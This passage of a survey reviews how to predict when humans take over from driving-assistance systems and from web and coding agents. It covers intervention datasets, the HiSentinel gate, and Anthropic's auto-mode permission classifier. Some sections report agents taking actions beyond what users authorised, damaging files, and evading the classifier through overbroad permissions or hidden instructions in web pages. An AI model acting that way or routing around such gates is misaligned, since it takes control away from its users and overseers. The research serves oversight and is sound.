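They measure closeness by looming, the speed at which the gap closes divided by the size of the gap. A car 60 metres behind another and closing at 4 metres per second has a looming of 4/60, or about 0.067 per second. The inverse, 15 seconds, is the time to collision if neither car changes speed.

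To find out how a human would respond, Wang and Zhou fitted a car-following formula from 1961 to 822 cases in which a driver had just taken over and was still behind the same car. Leaving out a short delay, the fitted formula is

braking = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^−0.22 × *Λ*

where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, *s* is the gap in metres and *Λ* is the looming. At a given speed and gap, twice the looming means twice the braking. The formula describes an average driver and predicted the movements of drivers outside the fitting data fairly well. Given the actual motion of the car ahead, its median error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres.

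They then applied the formula to the period before a takeover. They simulated what the fitted driver would have done, starting from the car's real position and speed one second earlier. Excess looming is the amount by which the real looming exceeds the simulated looming, or zero if it doesn't.

Suppose the car in the example is travelling at 20 metres per second. The formula gives gentle braking of about 0.8 metres per second squared. After one second, allowing for the lag in the car's response, the fitted driver would be closing at about 3.4 metres per second with 56 metres left, which gives a looming of about 0.061. If the assistance system doesn't brake at all, the car is still closing at 4 metres per second and the looming is about 0.071, an excess of 0.01.

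Wang and Zhou tested this on 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing on the one ahead. The system disengaged within three seconds in 308 of them. Each additional 0.01 of excess looming raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, after allowing for speed, ordinary looming and several other factors. This fits the idea that drivers step in when a car brakes later than they would.

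But excess looming hardly improved the predictions. Adding it to a model raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765 for drivers the model hadn't been trained on. Out of 1,000 random pairs of moments, each with one just before a disengagement and one not, the model with it would rank about nine more pairs correctly. A general-purpose model with access to the car's recent motion did about as well. The main benefit of excess looming is that it has a clear meaning, so engineers can act on it, for example by making the system brake earlier.

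The warnings were also much weaker than in Munich. At one setting, the model caught 57.8% of the disengagements and raised false alarms in 11.6% of the episodes without one. It caught only 38.3% at least a second ahead. It had no camera images and followed each episode for at most three seconds, so it shouldn't be expected to match Kuhn's figures. Its task was also harder. Kuhn's model had to tell trouble from random stretches of driving, but Wang and Zhou took their comparison episodes from the same drives as the disengagements, and in these, too, the car was closing on another vehicle.

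Anyone testing a takeover predictor for a web agent also has to choose which steps to compare takeovers with. If most of the comparison steps are scrolling and searching, the predictor can do well by flagging every payment page. Comparing payment pages where the user took over with payment pages where they didn't would show whether it can predict which purchases the user would stop.

### The driver takes over and the gap keeps closing

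A takeover doesn't immediately make the situation safe. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement.

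The arithmetic of braking explains part of this. If *c* is the closing speed and *s* the gap, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the one ahead, by more than *c*²/*s*. A car 40 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second must slow by more than 2.5 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. Until the driver brakes that hard, the time to collision keeps falling, even though braking is the right response.

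Drivers tend to step in when a situation is deteriorating, and the recordings can't show what the assistance system would have done if they hadn't, so the result doesn't mean that drivers made things worse. But it does mean that a forecast of the moment of takeover can come too late to be of much use. If a driver needs another second or two to regain a safe distance, the car should respond to the conditions that lead to the takeover, before she brakes.

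The logged time of a takeover can also be later than its actual start. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged, usually by a fraction of a second. A model that uses data from just before the disengagement may therefore appear to predict a takeover when it is only detecting that the driver has already started to brake or steer. Wang and Zhou left the driver's actions out of the model's inputs, and their main analysis included only episodes with no such action in the three seconds before the car began closing. When they repeated the analysis with the first press of a pedal as the event, the link with excess looming was almost unchanged. Studies of web sessions need the same check, because users often move the mouse towards a button before the software registers a takeover.

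### What a takeover label means

Before Wang and Zhou selected their 6,206 cases, they sorted the whole collection by what the driver was doing:

| Situation | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane or following a car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a traffic light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

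In about 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction. Many of these takeovers probably had nothing to do with a mistake. For example, the driver may have wanted to turn left, which the car's assistance system wasn't built to do. A predictor trained on all 16,446 clips would learn much more about junctions than about bad driving. It might still be useful for deciding when to hand over control, but its accuracy would be weak evidence that it could recognise danger.

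The remaining takeovers have mixed causes too. From a pool of 5,781, Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 that showed signs of danger, such as hard braking or a very short time to collision. In 43.1% of these, the car was rapidly approaching another, and in 10.9%, another vehicle suddenly cut in front. Most takeovers in the full pool were less dramatic, although the exact share depends on the researchers' thresholds for danger.

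Personal preference was the main reason for takeovers among Schwager and colleagues' Porsche commuters, and it can probably explain many of the undramatic ones. A driver may brake because she likes a longer gap, even if the shorter one is safe. Another may brake because she doesn't trust the system to detect the lorry ahead, even though it has. Both leave the same record as a driver who brakes because the car has failed to detect a lorry.

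Video doesn't reliably show why a driver took over. When members of Wang and Zhou's team labelled 325 clips a second time without seeing the first labels, the two sets agreed in 79.4% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). They had to judge only what the car was doing, such as turning or following, and a driver's motive is much harder to see. Schwager and colleagues learned drivers' motives by having them say their reasons aloud. A web agent could do something similar by asking a short optional question after each takeover.

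Disengagement records show when a system switched off, but often not why. Of the 308 disengagements in Wang and Zhou's main analysis, 209 began with the brake, 15 with the accelerator and 18 with steering alone. In another 54, the driver's last recorded action came more than two seconds before the disengagement, and in 12 there was no recorded action. A driver can cancel the assistance with a button, which doesn't show up in the pedal or steering data, and a system can also switch itself off.

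Whether these problems matter depends on what the predictor is for. Kuhn could reasonably treat a takeover as a sign of failure, because a professional safety driver is there to step in when the car isn't driving safely. The same assumption would be wrong for commuters, who also take over out of personal preference. Those takeovers are noise if the gate is meant to catch errors, but they are relevant if it is meant to respect the user's wishes.

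### From cars to software agents

The evidence for learning from recorded takeovers, as well as from a system's own uncertainty, probably applies to software agents too. Plans may also help predict when people will take over from these agents. A coding agent often lists its steps before it edits anything, and repeated rewriting of that list could be an early sign of trouble, like the conflicting paths of the BMW prototypes. None of the driving studies tested this on software, but it would be easy to try with logs of agent sessions that include the plans.

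In about 30% of the cases of rapid approach that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. They couldn't determine which part of the system was at fault. A predictor that relies on the same data would calculate the looming from a faulty gap, or from no gap at all, and so would be least reliable when the driver most needed to step in. A web agent's predictor would have the same problem if it worked from the agent's own summary of a page. If the summary leaves out the cancellation fee, the predictor can't predict that the user will object to it.

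Other features of driving have no good equivalent in an agent's work. Speed and distance explain much of when people brake, and they mean the same thing on every road, but no such pair of numbers describes a half-completed tax form. An agent's tasks also vary much more than motorway driving does, so a predictor may have few past cases that resemble the current one.

Drivers also notice more problems than web users do. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road, and she can see and feel the car getting too close to something. A web user may not be watching, and a wrong date on a form is easier to miss. The absence of a takeover is therefore better evidence that all was well in driving than in a web session.

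A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers almost 100 metres in seven seconds and can't stop in the middle lane to wait for an answer, so driving researchers work hard to gain a few more seconds of warning. Software agents have a large advantage here because they can usually hold their next action until the user returns. Their predictors need to be right only about that action, except when waiting also does harm, as when an airline is about to raise the fare.

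## Web and coding agents: predicting interventions from recorded sessions

Guo and colleagues recorded 20 people using a web agent and tested how well models can predict takeovers from these recordings, a data set called CowCorpus. Researchers working on coding agents have since trained a small model to predict whether an interruption would help the agent finish its task, regardless of whether a person would have interrupted.

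### Why and how people stepped in

The participants used CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights each action the agent proposes. The user can let the action run, pause the agent or take a different action herself. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant did ten tasks from Mind2Web, a standard set of web tasks, and ten of her own choice, for a total of 400 sessions. The agent averaged 7.1 actions per session on the standard tasks, and the participant averaged 1.6. On the participants' own tasks, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. The paper's total of 1,476 human actions is about three times what these averages imply. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some of the worst sessions.

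Guo and colleagues sorted the reasons for takeovers into three groups. Some takeovers corrected the agent's errors, such as picking a location filter before finishing a product search or repeating an action that did nothing. Others came from preferences that participants hadn't stated because they only noticed them while watching. Someone who asks for toothpaste may not think of the brand until the agent picks the wrong one. In the third group, participants helped with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and captchas, or stopped it as a precaution. Guo and colleagues give no counts for these groups, so it's unclear whether preference matters as much here as it did for the Porsche commuters.

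Interventions on a stuck agent may be among the easier ones to predict. In robot learning, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that a recent lack of progress predicted human interventions better than the quality of the robot's current action did.

To compare participants, Guo and colleagues calculated four numbers for each. Suppose a session has ten actions and the user takes the 4th, 5th, 9th and 10th. She has intervened twice in ten actions, a frequency of 0.2. Her four actions against the agent's six give an intensity of 0.67. On average, her actions come 70% of the way through the session. She handed control back after the first intervention but not after the second, so her handback rate is 50%. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four styles:

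| Style | How often they step in | When | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent does the whole task |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | They tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | They and the agent take turns |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They hand control back |

Guo and colleagues set the number of groups at four, so the algorithm would have returned four groups for any data. The groups average only five people each, so the styles describe these participants better than users in general.

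### How well the models predicted takeovers

Guo and colleagues left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions. That left 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing, of which about 37 were interventions. They split the data by session, not by person, so the test set can include people whose other sessions were in the training data. They fine-tuned two open models, Gemma 27B and the smaller LLaVA 8B, and compared them with commercial models that had no such training. F1 in the table is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.

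| Model | Step accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 on interventions | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | – | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 14.7% | 100% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 18.2% | 21.6% | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 22.1% | 56.8% | 0.318 | 0.243 |
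| Gemma 27B, untuned | 23.9% | 15.4% | 91.9% | 0.264 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 50.0% | 21.6% | 0.302 | 0.303 |
| LLaVA 8B, untuned | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.017 |
| LLaVA 8B, fine-tuned | 81.7% | 47.1% | 21.6% | 0.296 | 0.201 |

The fine-tuned Gemma is exactly as accurate as a model that never raises an alert. Its percentages correspond to 16 alerts, of which 8 correctly predicted takeovers and 8 were false alarms, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. It missed the other 29 takeovers. Its F1 of 0.302 is a little above the 0.257 for always raising an alert. If two of the eight correct alerts had been wrong, its F1 would have been 0.226.

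The model predicted takeovers better than chance, since 16 alerts at random steps would have caught only two or three. But with so few cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 37%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher F1 than the fine-tuned Gemma when it received two worked examples and could reason before answering. This result appears only in the paper's appendix. Gemini caught 21 takeovers, 13 more than Gemma, and raised 74 false alarms. It raised about five more false alarms than Gemma for each additional takeover it caught, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a needless question.

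The paper's main result is that fine-tuning raised the step accuracy of Gemma and LLaVA by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points, which it reports as a 61.4–63.4% improvement over base models. Untuned Gemma asked the user at about 220 of the 251 steps, so it was right only 23.9% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 85.3%, but a rule that never asks the user would also score 85.3%. Untuned LLaVA started at 18.3%, and its precision and recall imply that it gave neither of the two permitted answers on most of the 37 interventions. Some of its gain therefore probably comes from learning to answer in the right format.

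Guo and colleagues also measure timing. For each takeover, their Perfect Timing Score is

PTS = σ(*I* − 0.2 · Σ*d*²) / σ(1)

where *I* is 1 if the model predicts the takeover at exactly the right step and 0 if it doesn't, and *d* is how many steps too early each preceding false alarm came. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1. One additional alarm a single step early lowers the score to 0.94, and one that is three steps early lowers it to 0.42, although each interrupts the user once.

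The printed formula can't be the whole calculation. A model that never asks has *I* = 0 and no false alarms, so the formula gives it a score of σ(0)/σ(1), or about 0.68. That is more than twice the best model's score, yet the paper lists the never-asking model's score as 0. Presumably a further rule gives no credit for a missed takeover.

Further training LLaVA on each style helped somewhat. The specialised versions generally had the best timing scores on their own groups, except for the takeover group, which had only 11 interventions. The hands-on version did better on that group than the takeover version.

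All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and there appear to be no published results on CowCorpus for newer ones. A newer model might well do better, but it would still be predicting how people react to an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent built on a current model would probably make fewer and different mistakes.

### The trial of PlowPilot

PlowPilot, the extension that asks only when a takeover looks likely, uses the style-specific models. Guo and colleagues invited the original 20 participants to try it, and four came back. Twelve people who had used neither extension joined them. All 16 did 20 tasks and rated the agent on six seven-point scales, such as whether its behaviour matched their preferences. On average, their ratings were 36.8% higher than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot. They rated PlowPilot 5.25 for saving them time, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot.

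The study's design can't establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come solely from modelling interventions, even though the underlying agent was the same. They didn't randomly assign participants to an extension, 12 of the 16 had never used the old one, and the four who returned may have been unusually keen. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between the returning and new participants, but they could have detected only a very large difference with groups this small. For two of the six scales, they report only that *p* was above 0.01, so those differences could still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

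Even if the improvement is real, it may come from asking less often rather than from asking at the right moments. Comparing PlowPilot with a version that asks equally often but at random steps would separate the two explanations.

### Scheduling checks in advance

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled trial of a simpler idea. Their system calculates in advance the steps after which a check would save the most time, rather than predicting what the user will do.

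They first watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks each. In 33 of the 40 sessions, the participant saw that the result was wrong, went back through the steps to find the error and corrected it, usually by telling the agent to redo the work from there. The scheduling model follows this pattern. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

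*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + P(no error) · *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) · (*D*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1))

The sum runs over the steps from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time for the check, *D*ₘ is the time to look through the steps up to the error at *m*, and *R*ₘ is the time to redo steps *m* to *j*. *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step *k*. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the best next check for each step.

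If an agent makes an error at step 2 of an eight-step shopping task and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps. At 20 seconds per step, that takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. The check after step 4 saves no time if the error is at step 7.

In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent, with fixed speed and errors, as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with scheduled checks along the way and once with a check only at the end, in balanced order. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the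 error came late.

All of these paired tasks contained an error, so the 13.5% applies only to runs that go wrong. The success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed for each step imply that about a third of runs would have no error, and in those runs the additional checks only take up time. They also didn't test other schedules on people. In their simulations, checks at random steps did almost as well as the calculated schedule when the number of checks was about right, so how often the agent asks seems to matter more than exactly when.

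The right number of checks depends on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step task, the model schedules a check after nearly every step if the agent's success rate per step is 70%, but only one at the end if it is 99%. Zhou and colleagues assumed a rate of 87.5–93%, based on agents that completed about 30% of long tasks. More reliable agents would need fewer checks to save time, though the model leaves out other losses, such as those from an email sent to the wrong person.

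*Toward Interactive Web Agents* (Sun and Kok, 2025) proposes a statistical model that infers during the session whether the agent should continue or pause, but applies it only to simulated hotel bookings. Neither this paper nor the two trials compared predicted takeovers with a simple schedule, a comparison developers would need to choose between them.

### Errors that become visible too late

The scheduling model assumes that a user who checks will find the error, but in five of the 40 early sessions, participants didn't find it. Coding agents' errors can be harder to find because they may leave no visible sign for many steps.

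In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,794 runs by coding agents built on seven models, most of them from 2025. In the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16).

In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23. An overseer who relied on error messages would have taken over only then, after the work was already wasted.

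The chance to help is often brief. In half of the failed runs, the agent was beyond recovery within one step of the decisive error. The gap between the medians is longer because some runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but caught only 3.7–8.7% of failures before recovery became impossible. Giving it the task's requirements raised its overall recall from 18.2% to 28.8%, partly because an agent that ignores a requirement can look competent to anyone who doesn't know about it.

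Interrupting the agent at every error would also be a poor policy, because *Failure as a Process* found that the agent recovered from at least one error without help in 71% of successful runs.

### HiSentinel: predicting whether an intervention would help

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSentinel, a gate for coding agents designed to leave such recoverable errors alone. It reads each proposed action and can allow it, redirect the agent with advice, or pause to ask a human for information or permission. It is meant to intervene only when there is good reason to think this will help the agent complete the task.

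The best evidence about an action is what happens afterwards, but that isn't available to the gate in time. Zhao and colleagues therefore used recorded sessions, where the outcome was available for training. GPT-5.5 labelled proposed actions after seeing what came next. It was given human-written guidelines for judging whether a problem seriously threatened the task, whether the agent was already fixing it, and what an intervention would achieve.

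Human reviewers then examined 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570 of them (25.3%), often because the agent could recover from a minor flaw or was already dealing with the problem. The reviewers focused on proposed interventions, so they would have found few cases where GPT-5.5 wrongly let an action through. The final data set, SWE-Intervene, has 6,923 examples.

Pauses were rare in the recordings, so Zhao and colleagues took more examples from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions with real users. They found places where the agent had asked the user a necessary question, then removed the question and its answer. The gate has to recognise from the earlier steps that a question is needed. These labels therefore mark where agents asked questions rather than where users stepped in.

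People also find it hard to say when an intervention is needed. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators labelled a coding run of 56 actions. One annotator initially marked 53 as needing clarification, so the researchers discarded those labels and explained the task again.

HiSentinel learns from a larger "teacher" model that can see the recorded outcome. The gate itself, the "student", sees only the task, the history and the proposed action. Leaving out a scaling constant, the student's training loss for one example is

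−log *p*(*y* | *x*) + *λ* · *m* · KL(teacher ‖ student)

The first term is low when the student assigns a high probability to the correct label *y*, based on the information *x* available before the action. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and *λ* sets the weight of this term. The switch *m* is 1 only if the teacher gets the answer right and is more confident in it with the outcome than without it.

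Suppose the correct label is to intervene, and the teacher gives this a probability of 55% from the history alone and 90% when it is also given the failed test results. The switch is on, and training moves the student's probability towards 90%. If the outcome had instead lowered the teacher's probability from 70% to 60%, the switch would be off and the student would learn only from the label. Unlike the label, the teacher's probabilities also show how clear each case is.

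### Recognition scores and completed tasks

On held-out examples from SWE-Intervene, the larger version of HiSentinel, with 1.7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.79 for recognising interventions. It did much better on pauses (0.93) than on redirections (0.66). These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.302 on CowCorpus, because GPT-5.5 labelled all the SWE-Intervene examples using one set of guidelines, while CowCorpus records the decisions of people with different habits. On RootSE, an outside test of finding where a failed run went wrong, HiSentinel identified the exact step only 9.8% of the time, though no other method in the comparison did better.

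Zhao and colleagues also measured how many tasks three coding agents completed. One test had 50 real software problems, and the other had 100 tasks with important details removed:

| Coding agent | Software problems, alone | With HiSentinel | Tasks with missing details, alone | With HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

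In one case, the agent had to stop a documentation tool from warning about missing pages that an extension would generate. The agent proposed an edit that would have had no effect because the program would still have reached the old warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit and prompted the agent for a more specific correction. The agent then moved the check to the right place and passed the tests, while a run without HiSentinel failed.

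Not all interventions were this useful. On the 50 software problems, HiSentinel intervened 242 times with Qwen3-Coder, and Zhao and colleagues judged 109 interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The interventions turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure, raising the number of problems solved from 15 to 22. An untrained model of the same size that gave advice every five steps did more harm than good. It intervened 284 times, turning one failure into a success and six successes into failures.

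The gain for the strongest agent, Sonnet 4.6, is uncertain. With HiSentinel, it solved three more of the 50 problems but used 58% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Zhao and colleagues also changed how HiSentinel stored intermediate calculations. In theory this shouldn't affect its decisions, but small numerical differences changed some of them, and Qwen3-Coder solved 18 problems instead of 22. Since a technical change can shift the result by four problems, a gain of three is weak evidence that HiSentinel helps. No people took part in the study. A language model with the full task description answered the questions, so the "user" was always available and well informed.

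Comparing HiSentinel with *PAUSE* (2026) would be useful because *PAUSE* makes no predictions. It interrupts a coding agent once, at its first edit to the source code, and has another model write a repair plan before the agent continues. If *PAUSE* worked as well as HiSentinel, the benefit would come from stopping to plan, and there would be little need to predict when to stop.

### Would she step in, or would it help?

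HiSentinel is closer to learning to defer, where the best rule depends on whether the human would do better than the machine. It can also cover errors that no one would notice in time. When the agent moved into the wrong folder, a takeover predictor would have correctly predicted that the user would do nothing, but advice to check the folder at step 3 could still have saved the run. HiSentinel can also redirect the agent directly, so not every correction needs the user's attention.

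The disadvantage is that nobody can observe whether an intervention would have helped. A log shows whether the user took over, but not what would have happened otherwise. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are judgements made in hindsight, not measured differences between outcomes. If GPT-5.5 wrongly labels an agent as able to recover by itself, and the auditors don't review that example, HiSentinel learns the mistake.

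HiSentinel defines "help" as completing the task, which coding benchmarks check by running tests. If an agent reformats an entire file to fix one line and the tests pass, there was no reason to intervene by this standard, but many developers would have stopped it. The same applies if the agent deletes old notes that no test depends on. Takeover records can include such objections without anyone defining them in advance.

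A gate could use both predictions, redirecting the agent when advice is likely to prevent a failure and asking the user when she is likely to object to a choice that is hers to make. HiSentinel already pauses for some of those choices, but it learned to do so largely from questions that agents asked. To learn about the others, it would need records of users stopping agents that hadn't asked.

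## Coding agents in use: what users stop and what automatic reviewers block

Companies that sell coding agents hold many such records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) summarises how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked before most actions by default, but users could also let everything run and interrupt when they wanted to. Since then, Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI have each released a gate that reviews actions in the user's place. These gates assess whether an action is risky and whether the user authorised it, but they don't predict whether the user would step in.

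### When people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic counts interruptions per turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

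People who give the agent more freedom also stop it more, which Anthropic attributes to a difference in how they supervise it. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt it if they object. The 5% figure doesn't mean that new users object less, because it leaves out their refusals.

The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

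These interruptions are takeovers, since the agent hadn't asked for anything. They occur in 9% of turns, but the base rate for a gate that checks every action would be 0.9% if the average turn had ten actions. At that rate, if a predictor caught 80% of takeovers with a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one in eight of its alerts would be correct.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the reasons why the agent itself stopped, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

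| Why people interrupt | Share | Why the agent stops itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
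| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The listed reasons for interrupting, other than corrections, add up to 36%, and in many of those cases the agent's next action may have been fine. A user who interrupts because she has enough help to continue alone isn't objecting to anything, much like a driver who switches off the assistance to turn left. If she interrupts because the agent is slow, stopping to ask her a question would slow it down further. A predictor trained on all interruptions as a single category would lead the agent to ask in both situations.

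Other interruptions are clear objections. In one session from *SWE-chat*, the user asked the agent to update a README file, but it started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in. A misunderstood task or wrong direction was a reason for 65%, a wrong or overcomplicated approach for 54%, and changes beyond the request for 51%. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. (Respondents could choose several reasons, so these figures can't be compared with Anthropic's shares of interruptions.)

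The survey also gives some support for fitting predictors to individuals, as Guo and colleagues did with their four styles. Respondents rated how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Together these leave most of the variation unexplained, so a predictor based only on someone's general level of caution would still miss a lot.

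### Whether the agent asks at the right moments

Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupt it more often as tasks get harder, but this increase is smaller. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent's uncertainty is somewhat calibrated, but adds that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

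The counts can't settle this, because an agent that asked at random moments, in 4% of turns on simple tasks and 9% on complex ones, would show the same pattern even if none of its questions were useful. Some questions may also come from the product's design. In Plan Mode, for example, Claude Code presents a plan before it edits anything, whether or not it is uncertain.

A session log may show whether the user's answer to a question changed what the agent did, but not what would have happened if the agent hadn't asked. Moments when the agent didn't ask are just as hard to judge, especially in sessions where the user let everything run and may not have been watching.

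Anthropic's figures for its own staff are ambiguous for a similar reason. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent would explain both changes, but interventions would also have fallen if staff had watched less closely. The success rate depends on Claude's judgments of which tasks succeeded.

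### What an approval is worth

Answers to permission prompts are another possible source of training data for a takeover predictor, but they are nearly always yes. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts when Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, and 97% by August, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command to run some tests, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, a record of which plans people reject may be more informative about their preferences than thousands of approved commands.

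Some prompts also give users too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

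Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Such approvals were more common among respondents aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who weren't (43%). The answers are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

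People's habits can also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code submissions on GitHub by 400 people, each with at least ten reviews, and reports that approval rates rose and scrutiny declined. A higher approval rate alone wouldn't prove that reviewers had become careless, since the agents may have improved.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids this problem because the right answer was known. A research company replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

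A gate trained to predict the testers' answers would therefore usually let the dangerous command run. Time pressure can also make approvals misleading. Participants in Salerno and colleagues' study sometimes skipped the review because they were in a hurry.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's account of how it built the system, the agent can read and search files without the classifier's approval, and it can also edit files inside the project because the user can review those changes later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

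The classifier has two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions are to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | False alarms (10,000 actions) | Misses (52 overreaching actions) |
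|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is only about nine actions, so it is a rough estimate.

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Suppose the user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tries to delete them from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but took something the user had said or approved earlier as broader permission than it was.

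The classifier bases this decision on the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own text, which could lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, giving the classifier both made it worse at catching overreach.

Each time an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions herself. If the agent is running without a user interface, the session ends instead.

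False alarms do little harm when the classifier blocks an action, because the agent can try again. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions overreach. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless actions, so only one block in six would be right. A user would be annoyed to be asked about all 48 when so few of the questions were justified, but retries mostly take up the agent's time.

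Auto mode began as an option, and Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In current versions, it is the built-in default for all interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

### Two gates called Auto-review

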